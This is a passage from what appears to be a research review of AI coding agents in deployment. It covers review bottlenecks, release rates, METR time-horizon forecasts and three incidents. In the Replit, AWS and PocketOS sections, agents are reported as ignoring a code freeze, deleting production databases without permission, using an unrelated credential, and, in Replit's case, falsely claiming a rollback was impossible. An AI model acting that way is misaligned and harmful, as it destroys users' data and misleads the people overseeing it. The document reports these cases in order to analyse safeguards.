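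Acceptance is weak evidence as well. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Developers may have checked many of these on their own machines before merging them, but the record would look the same if they had merged them unread. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes which found that merging is a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

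### More code for each reviewer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

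The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers who took up AI tools with others whose AI use did not change in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so gains at other companies would probably be smaller.

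The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests a month went without human review as before, and that the number reviewers commented on rose by about two thirds. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and mostly handled the extra work by approving more changes without comment.

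A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, particularly if the change is simple. An automated reviewer may catch faults that a tired colleague would miss. But if it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, it may share that agent's blind spots, as the AI manager of Anthropic's shop shared those of the agent it supervised.

Changes that needed real discussion still faced long delays. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took about 63 hours or more before the surge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays fell mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

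Other evidence suggests that people are reviewing code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, on both AI-written and other code. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, so a few very active contributors probably explain much of it.

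*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub's figure that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It found that projects most often responded by restricting who may contribute. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its own maintainers, and Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. Even OpenAI's Codex project accepts no code from outsiders, on the grounds that writing code is the easy part with Codex's help.

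Restrictions save reviewers' time, but they also take away one way for newcomers to learn and earn trust. Some companies are trying to change how review works. Zed, which makes a code editor, reviews changes to one of its products inside conversations with agents and has turned off pull requests for that product. Treude and Baltes warn that such reviews don't appear in the usual records, so researchers could wrongly count the code as unreviewed. They found no test of whether any of the new methods helps reviewers find more defects.

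### From more code to more releases

A merged change reaches users only when the developers release a new version. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace the effect of AI tools through to release. They compared developers who had started using a tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

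| Measure | Combined effect of all AI coding tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 180% more |
| Projects worked on | 50% more |
| Releases | 30% more |

The 180% increase in commits combines the effects of three generations of tools. Software that completes lines as the developer types added about 40%, agents that work alongside the developer brought the total to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The 30% increase in releases doesn't include any effect from agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves. It is therefore fairer to compare 140% more commits with 30% more releases, which is still a large gap.

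Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the changes, combine them, test the product and decide that it is ready. In their model, AI output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A large increase in code therefore achieves little without more human work at the next stage. However, they estimated this value only from the effects of line completion, and they acknowledge that the model is highly simplified. Other causes could also shrink the effect from one stage to the next and produce much the same curve.

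Wordy code can explain some of the increase in lines, but it wouldn't increase the number of commits. Commits did not get smaller after developers adopted AI, so splitting the same work into more commits doesn't explain the increase either.

Delay probably explains part of the gap. The effect on lines and commits was stable from about the fifth week, while the effect on releases built up gradually. If delay were the main cause, releases should keep catching up after week 30. A count of releases can also understate progress, because a team that releases monthly will still have twelve releases a year even if each one contains twice as many improvements.

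Another possibility is that much of the additional code has little value, like the dashboard in METR's example, which the researcher might have skipped without AI. App stores provide some evidence for this. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%.

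Slow code review cannot explain why the apps were unpopular, because their developers had released them. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the apps were poor or good ones had trouble getting noticed among so many. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

### Whether agents save developers time

Releases would also rise only a little if agents produced a lot of code but saved developers little time. In early 2025, METR ran a trial to test whether AI saved developers time. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to speed them up. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

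That trial is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much, but it showed that developers can misjudge whether AI is helping them. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group surveyed.

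METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help, with tasks taking 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. However, both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

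The larger problem was which developers took part and which tasks they included. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves out the long task, AI appears to save no time.

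METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. And developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks it likely that AI sped these developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its new estimates are too low. But it calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

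### Repairs after the merge

At the company that ordered the doubling, He and colleagues looked for signs that faulty code was getting through. One sign is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and their share did not rise among developers who adopted AI. Together with other checks, this is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

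A revert rate doesn't count many of the problems in submitted code, however. Developers revert a change when they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and find it easier to remove the change than to correct it. By the time the second Maria Lopez complains, other parts of the refund program may depend on looking customers up by name. A developer will then fix the fault without reverting the change, and the revert rate will stay the same. The rate also doesn't count undiscovered security holes or working code that is hard to maintain. A company whose engineers read less of its code may even revert less, because they notice fewer faults.

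He and colleagues also checked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers couldn't see which files the fixes touched, and two weeks is a short time for a rare fault to appear.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code for longer. Xia and Miller tracked individual lines in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026, recording which later change altered or removed each line and why. Overall, agent-written lines were about as likely to need changing as human-written ones. But within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agent-written lines, compared with 2.7% of the human-written ones.

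That is 13 more lines in every thousand, a modest difference. After adjusting for the project and the type of file, Xia and Miller estimated that agent-written lines attracted bug fixes at a 51% higher rate, but the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 116%. People made more than half of these fixes. Some of the code Xia and Miller counted as human was probably also written with AI, which would make the measured difference too small.

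By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in popular Python projects. The data end in November 2025, and in these projects agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined work, where mistakes are easier to avoid. The two studies also count different things, since one pull request can contain a single faulty line or hundreds.

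Even if agents make no more mistakes per change than people do, a company that doubles its changes will have about twice as many mistakes to find. Review seems to matter. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more later changes to agents' code, relative to human code. That doesn't prove that skipping review caused the extra work, because projects that skip it may be careless in other ways. The six project characteristics they examined also explained only 6% of the variation together.

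## Coding agents that destroyed live data

Developers can usually fix faulty code with another change, but that change will not restore customer records the code has already deleted. Irreversible tool calls were rare in Anthropic's sample, but a single one can cost a company more than the agent has saved it.

Since mid-2025, coding agents have deleted live data or systems at several companies. Three of these accidents, all during ordinary work, are fairly well documented because the agent or hosting provider responded publicly.

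### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using Replit's agent to build an app. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters.

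The agent nevertheless deleted the production database, which held the app's live data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. In posts on 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin said the deletion had happened the day before. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had seen empty results from the database, panicked, and run a command called db:push without asking.

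Commands of this type change a database's structure to match the program's code. Prisma, which makes database tools, explains that they are meant for development, but that an agent can mistake them for a good way to update a live database. The agent probably first went wrong by treating the empty results as a fault to repair. Its explanation, which mentioned panic, is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question.

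Replit used a single database for testing and for live customers, so an agent working on the test version could also delete the live data. SaaStr admits it had not realised this. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

The freeze existed only as text in the prompt, and the scaffold did not enforce it. On 20 July Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze in such apps. Seconds later the agent broke the freeze again, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

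The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. Masad attributed the error to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents. If Lemkin had kept believing the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

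Replit announced several changes within days:

| Replit's change | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and live use, with the agent limited to the first by default | The deletion itself | Cases where a user gives the agent live access |
| One-click return to an earlier state, including the database | Lost data | Damage that nobody notices in time |
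| Access to Replit's documentation for the agent | The false claim about rollback | False claims about anything the documentation omits |
| A mode for planning only | Changes made when the user only wants to talk | Enforcing a freeze while the agent is working |

The separate databases are probably the most important change, because they protect live data even when the model ignores an instruction. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was already testing them and planned to move existing apps to them within weeks.

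They also make recovery a little more complicated. Replit's current documentation page *Data recovery* describes one method for the development database and another for the live one, whose history goes back seven days on the Core plan. An ordinary rollback no longer changes either database by default, according to another part of the documentation. A user who needs live data back therefore has to know about the second method and, on the Core plan, notice the damage within a week.

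### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to the system. According to the report, Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the software ran.

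Rebuilding from scratch is often a sensible repair in a test environment, where no customers depend on the system. Amazon's review of the incident is internal, so it is unclear whether the agent misidentified a live system as disposable or correctly identified it as live and rebuilt it anyway. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, as is normal for such a change.

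In its reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it. The company also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

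A misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose it over other repairs. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake by hand, but neither its account nor the employees' shows how likely an engineer was to do so. Amazon has a reason to blame the permissions because it sells Kiro, and some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were sceptical of the company's push for AI coding.

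The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error had caused both incidents and that the Q Developer outage had not affected a customer-facing service. In a later reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements are consistent if the Q Developer outage affected only the company's internal systems.

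Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

The dispute resumed in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document about later outages had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference had disappeared before a meeting on the subject. Amazon said only one of those incidents had involved AI, and that AI had not caused it.

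The December accident was the mildest of the three, since the service came back and neither account mentions lost data.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the Cursor code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed PocketOS's live database. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

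The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a key that authorises requests. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway's software deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

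It also removed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the company keeps offsite copies for disasters whether or not a customer sets up backups. These copies presumably saved the data. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The recovery came several days later, too late to prevent a Saturday without bookings.

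Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane wrote that every token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, limited to a workspace or a single project, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the token too much access. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. The older deletion route the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added one.

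Crane treats the agent's written explanation as a confession. As with Replit, the model produced it afterwards, so the record of the request is better evidence of what happened. The explanation is still useful because it quotes a rule against destructive commands that the user has not requested, so the rule was probably still in the prompt. The agent seems to have failed to follow an instruction it still had, which is a different problem from losing an early instruction in a long session.

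### Model error and access control

Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" treats the two explanations as alternatives. In all three accidents, better behaviour by the agent or tighter control of its access would probably have prevented most of the damage:

| Accident | Better behaviour with the same access | Better control with the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ask before running the command | Keep live data in a separate database |
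| AWS | Choose a repair that keeps the service running | Require a second person's approval |
| PocketOS | Ask about the credential, or check what the volume holds | Limit the token to domains, or delay the deletion |

Access control is much easier to verify than a model's behaviour. An engineer can test in a few minutes whether a token can delete a volume, but showing that a model will almost never try to delete one would take an enormous number of runs. Instructions in a prompt only influence the model's behaviour. Crane likewise argues that the tokens and the software that carries out deletions have to enforce the rule.

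Permissions help less when the task requires a dangerous action, such as issuing refunds. Confirmation prompts also fail often, because people who approve them all day miss most of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did. A 48-hour delay works better here because someone only has to notice the loss within two days, rather than recognise the danger beforehand. That is easy when a database is missing and much harder when a few records are wrong.

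Backups limit the damage only if they are recent, somebody knows how to restore them, and the agent's credentials can't delete them. At PocketOS, the agent's credentials could delete the company's own backups but not Railway's offsite copies. For more than a day, though, nobody could tell Crane whether those copies would help.

In other accidents, less data survived. A Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it mistook for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season.

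Some of these mistakes came from misjudging what a command would affect. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes one example. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one, so a program that follows it while deleting can erase files outside the folder it was meant to clear. The PocketOS agent similarly, and wrongly, assumed that its deletion would affect only staging.

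### What incidents can establish

One well-documented case can show that a failure is possible and how severe the damage can be. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, wrote that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", much as Masad had written about the Replit deletion. The deletion described by Antipov shows that a newer model could still confuse live and test systems a year after the Replit incident, but not whether such mistakes have become more or less common, because people now use agents far more.

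*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many comparable tasks agents ran. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million tasks, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

The number of cases is uncertain too. The Replit and PocketOS accidents became widely known because the customers posted about them, and the AWS one because employees talked to reporters, so any count probably misses accidents that nobody publicized. Reports can also overstate the damage. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

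Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To test whether they are, it would have to count the changes made with and without agents on systems of similar importance, then compare what share of each caused damage and how much. Aviation keeps count of flight hours, so the US regulator can use the target that Rabanser and colleagues cite, at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

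A company can't tell whether an agent is worth its risk without knowing how often it destroys data, even if nearly every task goes well. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and saves $20 on each, or $200,000 in total. It also deletes live data once in every 20,000 tasks, on average, and each deletion costs $1 million. The expected loss from deletions is $50 per task, so the company loses an average of $30 per task after savings. But in about 61% of years, no deletion would happen and the company would see only the $200,000 in savings.

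At that cost per deletion, the agent breaks even if it deletes live data once in 50,000 tasks. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than that, the company would need about 150,000 tasks without a deletion, which would take 15 years. It could reduce the cost of a deletion much sooner:

| Arrangement in the invented example | Expected loss per task | Net result per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent and access | $50 | $30 loss |
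| A model that makes the mistake half as often | $25 | $5 loss |
| The original model, with backups that cut the cost of a deletion to $20,000 | $1 | $19 gain |

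## What the deployments imply for forecasts of autonomous agents

Forecasts of agents that work alone for days or weeks mostly start from METR's time horizons. The argument has four premises: that the length of tasks agents can do will keep growing at its recent pace, that gains on benchmarks will carry over to real work, that reliability will rise far enough for people to stop supervising closely, and that organisations will then hand over the work.

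Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 41%. Deployment records are weak evidence on the first premise, because companies seldom time people on the tasks they give to agents. They bear more directly on the other three:

| Premise | What a deployment record can show |
|---|---|
| Task length keeps growing | Little, without timed human work to compare |
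| Benchmark gains carry over | Whether success on delegated work rises along with benchmark scores |
| Reliability rises far enough | How often unassisted runs succeed, and what the failures cost |
| Organisations hand over the work | What people delegate, and how much of it they still review |

Deployment records can show that benchmark gains have not fully carried over to deployed agents so far, but they can't rule out a change next year.

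### METR's trend from 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Part of that acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, steepening the trend. METR also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

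Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results of METR's November update. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times if it doubles every seven months. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year would take about 20 months at the faster pace and 40 at the slower one.

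The same update found weaker results on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at evaluation design, where METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because an agent that works alone for a week must repeatedly decide what is worth doing next.

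Two reanalyses this autumn left the growth rate mostly intact. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in their October study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard, but accounting for this mainly changes the estimates for older models. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest ones. However, METR's longest public tasks take about 30 hours, and difficulty may not rise at the same rate beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, a small improvement in a model could quadruple its time horizon.

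Nguyen and Fithian also report that when METR ran an agent several times on one task, the runs all had the same result in 83% of cases. The standard curve predicts about 60% if the runs are independent. Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks more than the curve implies, which would help a company that can tell in advance which tasks those are.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons. METR averages the times of successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 2.3-fold error in the horizons would move a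 forecast date by about four months at the faster pace, or eight at the slower one.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its stronger testers to the harder tasks. If it had, the hard tasks would presumably look shorter than they are, and the growth slower than it is.

A steady past trend also leaves future progress uncertain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

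### Forecasters who changed their minds

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, published a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours for similar tasks.

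Claude Opus 4.6 had changed one forecaster's mind. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of them reliably.

Assuming a 40-hour working week, GPT-6 Astra's reported result is near the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is provisional because METR has changed its tasks and OpenAI has since released a newer version of Astra.

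Cotra also argues that horizons may stop mattering once they reach a few weeks. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but companies split month-long projects all the time. Agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the individual tasks. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly could itself be a two-month task.

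A lot depends on the word "consistently". A 2,000-hour project consists of 25 pieces of 80 hours each. Without repairs, an agent that gets each piece right 80% of the time would complete the project about 0.4% of the time, and one that gets each piece right 99% of the time would complete it 78% of the time. If a perfect check followed each piece and the first agent redid any that failed, it would finish after about 31 attempts on average, instead of the minimum of 25. Cotra's argument is therefore far stronger where a person or program can tell whether two weeks of work are right.

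In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

Their own forecasts were later than the scenario, but moved towards it during the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's faster trend led him to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His impression of Opus 4.6 also led him to lower the 80% horizon he thought such a system would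 need, from three years to one. This last change is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to see "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to forecast automated coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they write that nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to automated coding, and that people disagree about whether horizon growth will accelerate. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers, but their predicted dates hardly changed. They prefer the speedup method, which is closer to what deployments measure.

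The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

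Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

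Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also cautions that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate concerns the pace of research at a company with many human researchers, so it is only indirect evidence of how long an agent can work without them.

### Naam's comparison with real work

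Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts fail at the second premise. He compares benchmark-based horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about delegated work and code changes inside their companies. He gets the benchmark-based horizons by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons.

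| Benchmark or forecast, at 80% success | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast.

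A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would follow the benchmarks about 18 months later at METR's faster pace, or three years later at its slower one. The forecasts would still come true, but later than predicted. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, extrapolating the benchmark trend will mislead people more each year.

Much of the ratio may come from measuring task length by different people's time. METR mostly timed newcomers, who took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would need, converting them to a newcomer's time would shrink the ratio from 33 to between two and seven. Critics of the forecasts could fairly reply that companies want to replace the work of people who know the project.

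The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. If these are treated as three-hour and six-hour tasks, a logistic curve through both points gives an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes, not far from Naam's figure. The half-life model, fitted to the three-hour tasks alone, gives 52 minutes. OpenAI's success rates on short tasks would show which estimate is more accurate.

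Benchmark estimates of 80% horizons are also unreliable. METR explains that its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the results for short and long tasks separately. As a result, an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The full title of Moss's article calls the 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off".

### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam lists is that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. Many of its benchmarks have clear answers that software can check, and converting the index to hours adds error. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is also beyond the 16 hours above which METR considered its older measurements unreliable. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. By his reasoning, a horizon 33 times shorter does not make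 an agent 33 times less capable.

This weakens the number more than the conclusion. Even if the conversion overstated the benchmark horizons tenfold, a gap of about three would remain.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not published success rates as detailed as OpenAI's. But the ratio of 33 compares how OpenAI's models perform on benchmarks with how they perform at work, so a lead at Anthropic would not change it, only make OpenAI a poor guide to the frontier. Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months to make up a factor of 33, even at METR's faster pace of progress.

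A stronger objection is that some tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, while METR's tasks have solutions. If 10% of tasks are impossible at every length, an agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Under the half-life model, this makes its 80% horizon look about half as long as it is. At 15%, the horizon looks less than a third as long, and at 20% the agent can't reach 80% on tasks of any length. Errors by the system that judges success have a similar effect. A modest rate of impossible tasks or judging errors could therefore explain much of Naam's ratio, although short tasks are probably impossible less often than long ones.

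Other writers object to using any fixed success rate. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that fixed rates understate progress relative to people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. An OpenAI researcher might not complete 80% of four-hour research tasks on the first attempt either. This is a fair point about comparing agents with employees, but a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised also needs to know the agent's own failure rate.

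Naam also has support. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, though Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what the gap means. Horizons have grown at similar rates in several other fields, which might count against Naam's argument. In a discussion on Transformer, an earlier critic of METR's chart responds that the benchmarks in those fields share the chart's faults, including guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train their models for all of them. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time a task took humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

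Naam's evidence suggests that a benchmark horizon of a working week does not mean an agent can do a week of ordinary delegated work. The horizon for ordinary work seems likely to be several times shorter, but the estimate of a 33-fold gap could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

### How long 99% would take

The half-life model can be used to estimate how long the third premise would take to come true. To go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a fixed length, an agent needs a half-life 69 times as long, or 6.1 doublings. That would take 22 months if the half-life doubles every 3.6 months, and 43 months if it doubles every seven. An agent that now completes a three-hour job half the time would complete it 99% of the time in autumn 2028 at the faster rate, or summer 2030 at the slower one.

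The model can also convert OpenAI's success rates into a growth rate. On three-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which implies that the half-life grew from about 1.4 hours to 2.7, a factor of 1.9. Over those seven months, METR's faster trend would have multiplied the half-life by 3.8, and its older, slower trend by two. Under this model, agents at OpenAI therefore improved at about the older pace.

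Both results change with the curve:

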